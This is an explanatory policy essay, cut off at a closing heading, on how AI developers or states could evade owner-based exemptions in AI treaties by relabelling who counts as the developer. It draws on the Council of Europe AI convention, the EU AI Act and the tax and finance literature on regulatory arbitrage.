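# Gaming owner-based exemptions in AI treaties by changing who counts as the developer

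## What is an owner-based exemption, and do any AI agreements contain one?

An owner-based exemption is a clause that releases a developer from some or all of a treaty's duties because of who owns, controls or sponsors that developer. A treaty that limits the development of artificial intelligence (AI) could set one limit for everybody, or it could set one rule for a defence ministry's laboratory and another for a listed company. Under an owner-based exemption, two organisations can run the same training job on the same kind of machines and have different duties.

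Because of that difference, a developer subject to the stricter rule can avoid it by relabelling, which means continuing the same work but changing its legal status or sponsor so that the lighter rule applies. Relabelling matters most for frontier developers, the organisations that train models at or near the highest current capability, because they are the ones a treaty on dangerous AI most needs to cover.

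As of November 2026, no treaty limits what frontier AI developers may build, so nobody has yet relabelled an AI laboratory to avoid such a limit. The Council of Europe's Framework Convention on AI is a binding treaty with a finished text, but it protects human rights and does not limit the size or capability of models. Its drafters still had to decide how far it would bind governments, companies and armed forces, and the clause they wrote is the best available example of the problem.

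### What a coverage rule can turn on

A treaty's coverage rule is the clause that determines which developers or activities the treaty binds. In an AI treaty, this rule can depend on who owns the developer, how the system is used, what the activity is, or where the activity happens. None of the sample clauses below comes from a real treaty.

| The rule turns on | Sample clause | What a developer would have to change to escape it |
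| --- | --- | --- |
| Owner | "This agreement does not apply to laboratories of a party's armed forces." | Its legal status, shareholders or sponsor |
| Use | "This agreement does not apply to AI developed for national defence." | The stated purpose, or the customer |
| Activity | "No developer shall train a model with more than N operations." | The training run, or the way inspectors count it |
| Place | "Each party shall ensure compliance on its territory." | The location of the data centre |

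Proposed activity rules usually rely on training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) used to train a model. The EU's AI Act already presumes that a general-purpose model has "high-impact capabilities", which bring extra duties, once its training compute passes 10^25 operations. Rules about place often use the broader jurisdiction-or-control formula, which makes a state answerable for all activity, public or private, on its territory or under its control.

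Owner-based and use-based exemptions can cover different developers, though they are easy to confuse because armed forces mostly do military work. A private contractor that writes missile-guidance software would benefit from a use-based exemption, which depends on what the AI is for, whoever builds it, but not from an exemption for state laboratories. The reverse is true of an army hospital that builds a tool for scheduling appointments. A developer that relabels itself to qualify would have to fake or rearrange its ownership for an owner-based exemption and its purpose for a use-based one.

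Drafters have two broad defences against developers who change owner to qualify for an exemption. They can write an owner-neutral rule, which applies equally to state and private developers, so that switching brings no advantage. Or they can keep the distinction between owners and add a look-through test, which classifies a developer by who controls, funds or benefits from the work rather than by who formally owns it.

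### Each evasion needs its own kind of treaty

Relabelling can run in two directions. In the state-to-private route, a state places treaty-limited work in a nominally private company. This is worthwhile only if the treaty binds states more tightly than companies. In the private-to-state route, a company seeks state ownership, sponsorship or contracts to claim an exemption meant for the state, which is worthwhile only if the treaty exempts state or military work.

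So a treaty with a single owner-based exemption should encourage either moving government research into a company or putting a company's research under a government sponsor, but not both. If the treaty exempted military laboratories and bound everyone else, a defence ministry that moved its research into a company would lose its exemption. If it bound governments and left companies to national law, a company that took on a government sponsor would take on extra duties. Both evasions are possible under one treaty only if it has more than one exemption, with some favouring government ownership and others favouring private ownership, as in the treaty the Council of Europe drafted.

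### Article 3 of the Council of Europe convention

The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation of 46 states that is separate from the European Union, adopted the convention in May 2024 and opened it for signature that September. The convention is meant to keep activities "within the lifecycle" of AI systems consistent with human rights, democracy and the rule of law (Council of Europe, 2024). Article 3 sets out which activities the convention covers. The accompanying explanatory report (Council of Europe, 2024) records what the drafters meant by each paragraph, though it carries a notice that it is not an authoritative interpretation.

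Under Article 3(1)(a), each party must apply the whole convention to AI activities of public authorities and of "private actors acting on their behalf". The explanatory report defines "public authority" as any entity of public law, from a municipality to a supranational body, and any private person who exercises official powers. It says "on their behalf" covers companies to which an authority delegates its responsibilities or which it directs to act, including those working under a public contract. The convention therefore still applies to a welfare ministry that hires a firm to run its fraud-detection model, and to the firm's work for the ministry.

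This is a modest look-through test. It catches outsourcing, the crudest form of the state-to-private route, but the text does not mention shareholding, funding or benefit. A state could found and mostly own a company, set up under ordinary company law, that trains models on its own initiative with no government contract. That company is arguably not an entity of public law, and nobody has instructed it to act. The point could be argued either way, but a state that wanted the company outside subparagraph (a) would have a respectable case.

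For other private actors, Article 3(1)(b) requires a party to "address risks and impacts" in a manner that fits the convention's object and purpose, rather than to "apply this Convention". The party may do this by applying the substantive chapters (II to VI) to companies or by taking "other appropriate measures". According to the explanatory report, the duty is binding but does not necessarily require legislation; administrative or even voluntary measures can satisfy it. Babická and Giacomin of the International Commission of Jurists object in *Understanding the Scope of the Council of Europe Framework Convention on AI* that neither the treaty nor the explanatory report settles what those other measures might be.

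When it signs or ratifies, each party must declare which of the two options it has chosen. Overheid.nl's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights*, an entry in the Dutch government's treaty database, reproduces in full the three declarations on record in October 2026. Norway will apply chapters II to VI to private actors. Ukraine will take other appropriate measures. The EU will use its AI Act to apply chapters II to VI to private actors that place AI systems on the EU market, make them available or use them there.

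Each government therefore decides for itself whether to have a state-to-private opening. Once the convention is in force for Norway, a Norwegian agency that moved a project into a private company would gain little, since the same chapters would still apply to it. Ukraine's declaration leaves a gap between the two regimes, and its size will depend on what the other measures turn out to be. The treaty forbids almost all reservations, but it lets a party amend its declaration "at any time", so a government that had closed the gap could reopen it by sending a notice to Strasbourg.

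A state could probably gain little by using the gap in this convention. Article 3(1)(b) forbids a party to limit its existing international human rights obligations when it deals with private actors, and those obligations bind it with or without the convention. A treaty that capped training compute would have no older body of law to cover what the same wording left out.

**National security.** Under Article 3(2), a party need not apply the convention to AI activities "related to the protection of its national security interests", but it must still respect international law and its own democratic institutions. This exemption is use-based because it depends on the purpose of the activity, not on who owns the AI. According to the explanatory report, it applies "regardless of the type of entities" that carry out the work, so it covers a start-up under contract to an intelligence agency as well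 as the agency itself.

It still opens the private-to-state route, because the release belongs to the treaty party and a company can hardly declare its own work a matter of national security. The company needs a government willing to treat its project as security work. A contract or formal sponsorship is the obvious way to show that it has one, and neither requires the company to sell any shares.

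**Research and development.** Article 3(3) excludes research on systems "not yet made available for use", whoever conducts it, unless testing could itself interfere with human rights, democracy or the rule of law. Babická and Giacomin point out that the original version of the convention expressly covered design and development. The exclusion is limited, since the drafters expected a system that later reaches users to comply in principle, including in its design. But the same exclusion would defeat a treaty that caps frontier training, because training happens before release. A developer that never released its model could stay outside such a treaty without relabelling itself or its work.

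**National defence.** Article 3(4) contains the most complete exemption: "Matters relating to national defence do not fall within the scope of this Convention." It has none of the conditions that Article 3(2) attaches to security work. The drafters took the wording from the Council of Europe's founding statute, which excludes defence from the organisation's scope. They added in the explanatory report that other international law still governs military AI.

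Together, these paragraphs make the effect of a government contract depend on which ministry signs it. Suppose a company has sold its model only to private customers, in a country that has chosen "other appropriate measures". If the welfare ministry hires the company to screen benefit claims, the company begins to act on behalf of a public authority, and the full convention applies to that work. If the defence ministry hires it, the convention does not cover the work. A company that wanted lighter duties would seek the defence contract and avoid the welfare one. If the welfare ministry wanted lighter duties for itself, it would look for a way to have the screening done by a company that it did not formally instruct.

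Sources disagree about how much a security or defence label can exempt. Babická and Giacomin call the security paragraph a blanket exemption. They contrast it with the approach of the European Court of Human Rights, which usually examines whether a restriction on a right is legitimate, necessary and proportionate. SecurityWeek, a trade publication, remarked that in times of geopolitical tension a state can define almost anything as relevant to national security. According to the explanatory report, however, the exclusion applies only "if and insofar" as an activity relates to national security. Ordinary police work stays covered by the treaty. Work on a dual-use system, one with both security and civilian purposes, also stays covered to the extent that its makers intend it for civilian purposes.

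That limit is sensible for a system whose uses can be listed and separated. A frontier model is a harder case, because one training run produces a model that later serves soldiers, office workers and schoolchildren. It is unclear what it would mean for the convention to cover that run "insofar as" the model serves schoolchildren.

The convention also gives outsiders few ways to check a label. Parties must report periodically on how they carry out Article 3(1)(a) and (b), but they do not have to report what they have left out under the security and defence paragraphs. If two parties disagree about the scope, they are to settle the dispute by negotiation or other peaceful means of their choice, and no court has compulsory jurisdiction.

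### The parliamentary objection, and the state of ratification

Article 3 was a compromise between governments that wanted companies fully covered and governments that wanted them left out. The Council of Europe's Parliamentary Assembly, made up of members of national parliaments, had long favored full coverage. In April 2024 its legal affairs committee examined the final draft, with the Icelandic parliamentarian Thórhildur Sunna Ævarsdóttir as rapporteur. In a draft opinion included in its report, *Draft Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* (Ævarsdóttir, 2024), the committee argued that private entities develop and deploy many AI systems and that a separate approach for the private sector "creates a significant loophole".

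The committee argued that the treaty would lack legal certainty, because nobody could predict its obligations from its text if each party decided by declaration what it owed in respect of companies. It also argued that states already have positive duties under human rights law to protect people from abuses by private actors. Those duties appear in the case law of the European Court of Human Rights and the UN's guiding principles on business, and a treaty that weakens the duty for companies is hard to reconcile with either. The committee did not mention relabelling. It was worried about companies that are already private, but its objection is stronger if public bodies can choose to become private or to work through private companies.

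Ævarsdóttir's committee wanted to delete the defence paragraph of the exclusions and rewrite the security paragraph so that a party "may restrict" the convention where an activity is "necessary" to protect security or defence interests. "Necessary" is a much stricter test than "related to", and the change would have put defence work under the same conditions as security work. The amended exclusion would still have depended on how the AI was used, so a company with a defence contract could still have claimed it, though it would have needed a stronger argument. The treaty as signed keeps both paragraphs in the form the committee opposed. The committee proposed no amendment on the private sector, but urged member states to close the gap through their declarations. Norway and the EU have so far come closest to doing what it wanted.

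The convention is not yet in force. Overheid.nl listed 21 signatories in late October 2026, including the United States, the United Kingdom, Japan, Canada and Israel. Albania was the latest to sign, in June. Only the EU had ratified the convention, which the Council of Europe (2026) reported it did in May 2026. Entry into force requires five ratifications, at least three of them by Council of Europe member states, and then a three-month waiting period. Since the EU is not a member state, four more signatories must ratify, including at least three member states.

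China cannot sign the convention because only Council of Europe members, the EU and the outside states that took part in the drafting may do so. Once the convention is in force, China could join by invitation if every existing party agreed. So even a fully ratified convention would for now leave out one of the two countries whose developers matter most for a cap on frontier AI.

### The EU AI Act exempts by purpose

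The AI Act is EU legislation, not a treaty, but its drafters faced the same choice over military work and wrote a tighter clause. Article 2(3) excludes AI systems that someone places on the market, puts into service or uses exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, "regardless of the type of entity" that does so. Under Recital 24, in the Act's explanatory preamble, this applies whether the entity is public or private.

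The strongest argument for writing exemptions this way is that a change of owner alone does not affect whether the exclusion applies, so neither evasion works. If a defence ministry transfers a targeting system to a contractor, the system remains outside the Act. If the state buys all the shares in a company that sells a hiring tool to employers, the tool stays within the Act because it is still a hiring tool.

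A developer can still try to change a system's purpose, or how it describes that purpose. The word "exclusively" in the Act's exclusion makes this harder. Under recital 24, the provider of a system with both an excluded and a non-excluded purpose has to comply with the Act. A military system that someone uses for civilian or police work, even temporarily, also falls under the Act for that use. ECNL (2022), from the European Center for Not-for-Profit Law, quotes a similar rule in an early draft from the Slovenian presidency of the EU Council, under which a system built exclusively for military purposes would lose its exclusion if anyone used it for something else. The convention's exclusion, by comparison, requires only that activities be "related to" security, and the word "insofar", which narrows it, appears in the explanatory report but not in the treaty.

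A frontier developer with a public product would thus gain little from Article 2(3), because the version it sold to the public would remain covered no matter how many defence contracts it took. But a laboratory that trains models only for a defence ministry meets the "exclusively" condition without any pretence, so it is exempt. That is tolerable in a law about products on the European market, since the laboratory's model never reaches that market. In a treaty meant to prevent anyone from training a dangerously capable model, a clause copied from the AI Act would exempt the same laboratory, even though it might be the one other governments feared most.

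### US–China talks in November 2026

A cap on frontier AI development would need both the United States and China, and their governments are not negotiating one. After a summit in late September 2026, they announced a dialogue and a channel for reporting incidents to each other. According to *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), a ChinaTechNews.com report, the White House called the dialogue a "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue", using President Trump's preferred term for AI, while the Chinese State Council called it an "AI Dialogue". Both announcements provide for an exchange of views on risks and benefits, with the next exchange due in or by November, but neither limits what anyone may develop.

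US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent described the plan in similar terms in November. In remarks carried by the Russian state agency Sputnik in *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026), he said the channel would let each side promptly warn the other of serious incidents. He also expected the two countries to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release. Experts who spoke to the US broadcaster Voice of America for *US, China plan AI incident channel* did not expect talks on comprehensive AI governance. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations said at a panel the council hosted that the summit's limited results might be close to the most the relationship would allow. Complete drafts of a treaty with a cap exist, but they come from outside government, including one by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a US nonprofit.

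Even the incident channel will need something like a coverage rule. Paul Triolo, a technology policy analyst at the consultancy DGA-Albright Stonebridge Group, told VOA that each government would first have to require its major AI companies to report serious incidents domestically. The two governments would then have to agree on a threshold for telling each other, he said. A reporting requirement that covered only companies would miss an accident in a military laboratory, unless the governments also agreed to report on their own work.

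## Why would anyone change a developer's label rather than its conduct?

A developer that wants to train a model above a treaty's limit can give up the model, train it in secret, or relabel itself as an exempt developer. Training in secret means hiding a very large amount of computing power. Relabelling may take only a share transfer or a government contract, and the developer can do it openly because it formally complies with the treaty.

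Lawyers call this kind of move regulatory arbitrage. They have studied it mostly in tax and finance, and their theory only partly applies to AI treaties.

### Same business, different rule

The tax scholar Victor Fleischer set out a general theory in his article *Regulatory Arbitrage* (2010). Its abstract, reproduced in TaxProf Blog's *Fleischer* (2010), describes parties who exploit a gap between the economics of a deal and its regulatory treatment by restructuring the deal to cut regulatory costs "without unduly altering the underlying economics". That condition separates a change of label from a change of conduct. A pollution tax is meant to make a factory emit less, but the factory could instead avoid the tax by emitting just as much through a subsidiary in a different legal category.

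Pollman (2019), in *Tech, Regulatory Arbitrage, and Limits*, retells Fleischer's example of a company that would be better governed if it incorporated in Delaware but chooses Bermuda to save tax. Its business is the same in either place. She also takes a case from the legal scholar Kristelia García that is closer to a change of developer status. Pandora, an internet radio service, bought a terrestrial radio station to qualify as a mixed-use company and owe lower music royalties. The statute neither contemplated nor forbade this. An AI company that took on one small defence contract to qualify as a military developer would be doing much the same thing.

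In ordinary financial arbitrage, traders buy an asset where it is cheap and sell it where it is expensive, which pulls the two prices together. *The Law of Two Prices* (Partnoy, 2019, *Georgetown Law Journal*, vol. 107) argues that the gap persists when it comes from regulation. Companies do not use up a tax advantage by claiming it, and developers would not use up a treaty exemption either. The exemption would last until the treaty's parties changed the rule.

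Firms can respond to such a gap on a very large scale. After the United States reformed its derivatives market ahead of other countries, US banks moved up to 60 percent of their over-the-counter derivatives activity abroad, according to Gandré, Mariathasan and colleagues (2021). The banks changed the location of the trades but not the owner, so the figure is not a forecast for owner-based exemptions. It does show how much business can move when firms already operate on both sides of a regulatory boundary.

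### What makes relabelling expensive

Pollman wonders why companies don't exploit more gaps between rules, since such gaps are so common. In her account, Fleischer names five constraints: anti-avoidance rules in the law, transaction costs, lawyers' professional reputations, their ethics, and the political capital a company spends when it needs officials to approve a deal. He suggests that the professional and ethical constraints may be "almost trivial" in practice.

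Avoidance is also less attractive when it forces a company to make a worse product. Gnutella, a file-sharing network, had almost no central operator, because its designers wanted to escape the legal liability that had brought down its predecessor, Napster. The design served that purpose but caused stability and performance problems. A company can game an owner-based exemption without making its product worse, because it can keep the same chips, engineers and training run.

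Pollman adds that a company that picks a legal category for one advantage also gets everything else attached to it. For an AI company, becoming a state laboratory could mean public-sector pay, secrecy rules and the loss of foreign customers. A ministry that moved its research into a company would have to give up some control, or at least appear to. I expect these side effects to be a much bigger burden than the legal paperwork.

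Pollman also describes public anger as a constraint. Uber lost its London licence in 2017 after a run of scandals, including its use of a software tool to evade enforcement elsewhere. It won the licence back in 2018, for a shorter term than normal and with new oversight. Pollman notes that this pressure works only if the public can see what a company is doing, which makes it a weak check on a classified military project.

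### Which developers are close substitutes?

How easily a developer can change its status also depends on where drafters draw the line. Weisbach (1999), in *Line Drawing, Doctrine, and Efficiency in the Tax Law*, advises lawmakers to keep close substitutes, meaning things that people readily swap for one another, on the same side of a line. His main example is an old US test for whether a business owed corporate tax. It compared the business with an idealised corporation on four factors, including centralised management and unlimited life. A business with three of the four counted as a corporation, and its profits were taxed twice, while a partnership's profits were taxed once.

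Businesses learned to fail the test without changing much. For instance, a firm did not have unlimited life if a member's death or withdrawal would dissolve it, but the members could agree to prevent the dissolution. The limited liability company, a legal form that spread in the 1980s and 1990s, gave owners most of the advantages of a corporation while the tax authority treated it as a partnership. As a result, the four factors raised little tax and created a lot of work for lawyers and accountants.

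The Treasury dropped the four factors in 1996 and moved the line, roughly, to public trading, so that a business whose shares trade publicly is taxed as a corporation. Weisbach expected fewer businesses to avoid the new line, because a company that needs money from the stock market has no easy substitute for a listing. But in 2007 Blackstone, a private equity firm, sold shares to the public through a structure that kept partnership taxation. In *Taxing Blackstone*, Fleischer (2007) defended a bill against that structure as a response to gamesmanship, but he thought it fell short of the real goal, which was to tax the returns from managing financial assets consistently whatever the form of the business. The equivalent in an AI treaty would be an owner-neutral rule.

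A treaty's definition of a "state developer" could easily resemble the four-factor test. Drafters might list who holds the shares, who appoints the directors, whether the staff are civil servants and where the money comes from. But a defence ministry can get the same model from its own laboratory or from a company that has no other customer. These are close substitutes for the ministry, and on Weisbach's advice a treaty should treat them alike. A distinction between developers that serve only the state and developers that sell to the public would be harder to game, because a company could change category only by starting or stopping sales to the public.

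Abolishing the distinction would be even cleaner, but negotiators may not have that choice. Weisbach (2000), in *An Efficiency Analysis of the Line Drawing in the Tax Law*, assumes that policymakers can usually move a boundary but cannot eliminate the categories on either side. AI negotiators would face the same constraint if one government refused to sign any treaty that covered its military laboratories.

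Somebody will be close to any legal line, wherever it is drawn. Fox and Goldin (2020), in *Sharp Lines and Sliding Scales in Tax Law*, observe that a sharp line turns a small change in circumstances into a large change in legal treatment, and that is what an avoider looks for. When the US Treasury proposed rules in 1980 to separate debt from equity, investment bankers quickly designed an instrument that counted as debt under the rules, although no court would have called it debt before. The Treasury withdrew the rules before they took effect.

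One part of Weisbach's reasoning should not be carried over to a treaty that limits dangerous training. He wants to minimise waste, so he does not mind a line that people cross cheaply. In one of his examples, a single business spends $99 to avoid the first line, while four businesses spend $20 each to avoid the second. The second line wastes only $80 in total, so he counts it as more efficient. For the treaty, the first line would be better, because four developers outside the limit are worse than one, however little they spent to get there. Weisbach leaves this sort of harm out of his model because he assumes governments will deal with it through separate corrective taxes.

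### When relabelling pays

Weisbach imagines ten businesses that each face a $100 corporate tax. Four of them can avoid it at a cost of $30, $60, $80 and $90, and they do. The rest would have to spend more than $100, so they pay the tax. A similar comparison works for a treaty if it includes the risk of a penalty. Neither Weisbach nor Fleischer gives the condition below, which is only an illustration with made-up numbers. Relabelling pays when

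V > C + pF

where V is the value of the exemption to the developer, C is the cost of changing status, p is the chance that someone successfully challenges the new status, and F is the penalty if they do.

Suppose V is 10, C is 0.2, p is 0.1 and F is 5. The right-hand side is 0.2 + (0.1 × 5) = 0.7, so the developer gains 9.3 by relabelling. Now suppose detection is certain and every challenge succeeds, so p is 1. The right-hand side rises to 5.2, and the developer still gains 4.8. Better monitoring alone cannot deter this developer, so C or F must also rise.

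| Case (V = 10 throughout) | C | p | F | C + pF | Does relabelling pay? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Starting case | 0.2 | 0.1 | 5 | 0.7 | Yes |
| Certain challenge | 0.2 | 1 | 5 | 5.2 | Yes |
| Certain challenge, doubled penalty | 0.2 | 1 | 10 | 10.2 | No |
| Unlikely challenge, huge penalty | 0.2 | 0.1 | 100 | 10.2 | No |
| Unlikely challenge, costly change of status | 9.6 | 0.1 | 5 | 10.1 | No |
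| Certain challenge, fairly costly change of status | 5.5 | 1 | 5 | 10.5 | No |

If changing status costs the developer 0.2 (C), the penalty (F) must be at least 9.8 to deter it when a successful challenge is certain, and at least 98 when the chance is one in ten. If the penalty is 5, changing status must cost at least 5 to deter the developer, even when a successful challenge is certain.

The chance p is lower than the chance of discovery, because the other parties must also establish that the developer's new status does not count. They must do this even if the public company register lists the new status and everyone knows what happened.

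These numbers also apply only if the developer keeps the benefit after it loses the challenge. In tax cases, the taxpayer usually loses V as well as paying the penalty, because an authority that wins collects the unpaid tax. The condition then becomes (1 − p)V > C + pF, and with the original C and F, relabelling stops being worthwhile once p passes about 0.65. Which condition fits an AI treaty depends on when the other parties win. The developer loses the whole benefit if they win before training starts, but if they win a year after training ends, it already has the model, and taking it away would require an order to delete it and some way to verify that no copies remain.

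Not every developer will decide by calculating whether relabelling is to its advantage. Murray (2026), in *The Offshore Origins of Regulatory Arbitrage*, traces how a calculating approach to rules spread from offshore finance to the core of compliance work, and argues that it undermines society's ability to manage risks collectively. A developer that sees the treaty limit as an obligation, rather than one more factor to weigh, may decline to relabel even when it would benefit from doing so.

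### The government that must comply also issues the label

In a tax dispute, the company wants the lighter treatment and the tax authority wants the revenue. Marjosola (2021), in *The problem of regulatory arbitrage*, likewise treats financial regulation as an implicit contract between a regulator and regulated firms, with arbitrage as one of its hazards. An AI treaty, by contrast, would bind governments, which also register companies, buy their shares, award them contracts and decide what counts as a military project. If a ministry and a company both want the company to count as private, there may be nobody inside the country with a reason to object.

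Banking offers a partial parallel. Henderson and Tung write in *Reverse Regulatory Arbitrage* that banks "got to pick their regulators" before the financial crisis, which led to a race to the bottom. But those regulators were separate from the banks, while a state that relabels its own laboratory is both the regulator and the regulated party.

This lowers C, because the government can waive its own procurement rules or pass a law to make the change easier. Fleischer's political constraint mostly disappears, since the officials whose approval the company needs support the change. And p now depends on foreign governments, which have to build a case from outside. An anti-avoidance clause will not raise p much if the only body that applies it is the government that benefits.

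States and companies do not always agree about relabeling. A company may not want to be owned by a ministry. A government that fears what its own companies are building will want the treaty to bind them, and will police labels closely. The problem is worst where a government regards its leading developer as a national asset.

The penalty also differs, because no authority above the parties can fine a state. The other side can protest or impose sanctions, but its main response is to stop restraining its own developers, so F is mostly the value that a state places on the other side's restraint. If that value is 50 instead of 5, and V and C stay at 10 and 0.2, relabelling stops being worthwhile once p reaches about 0.2. If the state believes that the other side is already cheating, F is close to zero and almost nothing deters it from relabelling.

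Withdrawing restraint is also a clumsy penalty for a small offence, because a government that abandons the treaty over one dubious company loses its own protection under it. The government may prefer to tolerate the company, and a state considering relabelling can predict this.

The party that gains from a new label also doesn't necessarily bear the penalty. If a company persuades its government to designate it as a military developer, the company gets the exemption, while the whole country bears the loss of foreign restraint. The company's own calculation is then close to V > C, with no penalty included, so its government has to be the one to refuse.

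### Developers that count as neither state nor private

A developer labeled differently under different rules may escape both the strict rule and the lighter one. Tax lawyers know this problem from hybrid entities, which one country treats as a corporation and another as a partnership or a branch of the owner. The 1996 reform that Weisbach praises made hybrids easier to create by letting a business choose partnership treatment in the United States while remaining a corporation under foreign law. He reports that by 1998 the Treasury was already trying to stop companies from using them.

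For example, a parent company in country A might own a hybrid in country B, which in turn owns an operating company there. The hybrid pays the parent 100 in interest. Country B treats the hybrid as a corporation, so it allows a deduction for the interest, which offsets 100 of the operating company's profits. Country A treats the hybrid as part of the parent, so under its law the parent has paid itself and has no income to tax. Neither country taxes the 100, although each has applied its own law correctly.

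The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy states, addressed these mismatches in Action 2 of its project on base erosion and profit shifting (BEPS). Its 2015 recommendations make one country's tax treatment of a payment depend on the other's. Country B should refuse the deduction if country A does not tax the payment. If country B allows the deduction anyway, country A should tax the payment.

An AI treaty could produce the same double non-coverage if it used two different tests to separate state developers from private ones. Suppose one rule caps training by state developers, defined by majority state ownership, and another makes governments license private developers, defined as companies that do not act on a state's behalf. A company that has only private shareholders but trains models solely on a defence ministry's instructions would escape both rules without faking anything. The cap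 would not apply because the state owns none of the company, and the company would need no licence because it acts on the state's behalf.

Two governments can leave a training run unreported by each defining the developer as the other's responsibility. For example, country A's sovereign wealth fund might own a developer that is incorporated and trains its models in country B. Country A could class the developer as private because it is an ordinary company under country B's law, while country B classes it as an arm of country A's government. If each government reports only the developers it considers its own responsibility, neither will report the training run.

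A residual category closes the first gap. Article 3(1)(b) of the Council of Europe's convention does this by covering private actors outside Article 3(1)(a), and a training cap could likewise class every developer as private unless it meets the definition of a state developer. The second gap needs a rule closer to the OECD's, which would let country A leave the developer to country B only if country B had accepted responsibility for it. That may be harder to achieve than in tax, because tax authorities generally want their lost revenue back, while country A may be happy for no country to count its developer.

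## How could a state move treaty-limited AI work into a private company?

Suppose a treaty forbids state laboratories from training any model with more than 10^25 operations but lets companies do so with a licence from their own government. A defence ministry that wants a model trained with ten times that many operations could have a company train it, and the government could issue the licence. The ministry would then have to secure the use of the model without owning the company.

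A frontier project needs money, computing power, staff and data, and it produces model weights, the numbers needed to run the model. A government can supply or obtain each of these by contract.

### What a state can keep by contract

If the ministry funded the project by buying shares, the company might count as a state developer. The ministry could instead sign an advance purchase commitment, which is a promise to buy a product that does not exist yet if it meets an agreed standard. If the training run costs $1 billion, for example, the ministry could promise to buy $1.3 billion of access to the model over three years. The company could then borrow against that promise to pay for the run, and the ministry would appear in the paperwork only as a customer. If only a model above the state limit could plausibly meet the agreed standard, the ministry has in effect ordered a training run above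 the limit, even though the contract never mentions training compute.

The state can provide computing power through cheap time in public data centres or priority access to scarce chips. Governments already do this for reasons unrelated to any treaty, so a subsidy alone is poor evidence that the government runs the project. RAND's *Full Stack* (2025) describes subsidised computing for Chinese developers, an $8.2 billion AI fund for start-ups and a national network, still under construction, to pool public and private data centres. But RAND attributes most of the growth of Chinese AI to private firms, and considers the state's allocation of chips one of the policy's wasteful parts.

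A ministry can also second its researchers, which means lending them to the company for a fixed term. They keep their government jobs, spend two years on the project and come back knowing how to train a large model, including the parts nobody wrote down.

Sharing secret data with a company is riskier, but the ministry may not have to. Simmons-Edler, Lushenko and colleagues (2025) point out in *Military AI Needs Technically-Informed Regulation to Safeguard AI Research and its Applications* that civilian AI needs unusually little change to serve military purposes. The company could train a general model on ordinary text and code, and the ministry could then train its own copy a little further on secret data. If the company uses 10^26 operations and the ministry adds 10^23, the state laboratory has used one percent of its allowance. A treaty that limits each laboratory's own training runs would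 permit this, but one that limits all the computing that went into a model would not, because the ministry's copy took more than 10^26 operations in total.

For that second stage, the ministry needs the company to license the weights back to the state, ideally with a permanent right to run and modify them on government servers. Agencies do not get such rights easily. GAO, the audit office of the US Congress, lists obtaining data rights among the long-standing purchasing problems that also affect AI. But a government that pays for most of a project has more bargaining power than an agency that buys a finished product.

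The ministry can also arrange to take over later. It might hold an option to buy the company at a fixed price, or a step-in right, which would let it run the project in an emergency. If the treaty restricts only training, the ministry can wait until the model is finished and then nationalise the company. The state would own a model above the limit, but no state laboratory would have trained it. Many governments could requisition a company under emergency laws anyway, so the lack of a takeover clause is only weak evidence that the state can't take over.

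Tracking how AI chips are used would not expose these arrangements. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) proposes tracking AI chips, inspecting data centres and checking what each one computes. These methods might reveal that a company had carried out a very large training run, but under the treaty imagined here the run is legal if the company is private, and the chips hold no record of who ordered the model. The paper also recommends whistleblower programmes and interviews, which suit this problem better because an employee may know who gave the order.

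### Procurement, encouragement and direction

A ministry and a company can have three kinds of relationship that are hard to tell apart from abroad. In ordinary procurement, the ministry buys a model or a service and the company decides how to make it. In a welcomed project, the company builds something for its own reasons, and the government approves and may help. In a directed project, the company trains the model because the government told it to. Only a directed project is clearly the state-to-private route. In the other two, a real private developer is in charge, and the drafters chose to treat private developers lightly.

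Subsidised chips, seconded staff and a large government contract could appear in any of these cases. The useful test is whether the company would have trained this model, at this size, without the state. Nobody can observe that directly, but some facts provide evidence.

| Evidence | Ordinary procurement | Welcomed project | Directed project |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Where the project began | The ministry described a need and the company chose the method | In the company, before any state support | In the ministry, perhaps in a laboratory that has since closed |
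| Other customers | Usually some | The main expected source of income | Few or none |
| Who bears the loss if it fails | Depends on the contract | Mostly the company's investors | Mostly the state |
| Who can stop it | Either side, on the contract's terms | The company | The ministry |

These are tendencies, and a real project could match one column on some rows and another column on others. A start-up may sell only to the army because it failed to find other customers.

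There is usually much less public evidence than the table requires. According to *China's Military Uses AI for Cyber Drills, US Report Raises Concerns* (2026), a syndicated story on ChinaTechNews.com, two committees of the US House of Representatives found that people linked to a Chinese military cyber intelligence unit had repeatedly visited the Beijing headquarters of Zhipu, a leading AI developer, most recently in August. What they discussed is not public, so the visitors could equally have been giving orders or watching a sales demonstration.

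Wakeman (2026), in *Pentagon hands Palantir up to $244M in no-bid work*, reported that a Pentagon memo ordered US agencies to find uses for the software of Palantir, a data analysis company. The memo gave none of the required justifications for awarding work without competition. No one has published a similar written instruction favouring Zhipu. However, the memo only covers what agencies buy, so it is evidence of favoured procurement but little evidence that the government directs what Palantir builds.

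The general law of state responsibility has a similar test. Under Article 8 of the International Law Commission's articles, which the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) reproduces in its online casebook, private conduct counts as the state's if the person is acting on the state's instructions, or under its direction or control, "in carrying out the conduct". Because of that last phrase, a government that complained about a foreign training run would have to show that the other state instructed, directed or controlled that particular run. Friendly relations between a ministry and the company would not be enough.

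A trade dispute over Hynix, a Korean maker of memory chips, shows that findings of state direction can differ even when the company and the government are the same. Japan claimed that the Korean government had directed private creditors to help rescue Hynix, which would have made the rescue a subsidy. According to *Japan–Countervailing Duties on Dynamic Random Access Memories from Korea*, a World Trade Organization panel accepted this claim for the restructuring of October 2001 but not for that of December 2002. On appeal, the Appellate Body disagreed with how the panel had assessed the evidence. An AI treaty might have no panel, and the other parties would have to judge the case from outside the country.

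Some projects may also start without any instruction from the state. If a company's managers know what the ministry wants and expect to be rewarded for doing it, they can start the project before anyone asks. Investigators who later read every email would find evidence only that the company made its own decision.

### Who supplies military AI now

No treaty limit is in force, so researchers have no evasions to study, but they can measure how much armed forces already rely on private suppliers for AI.

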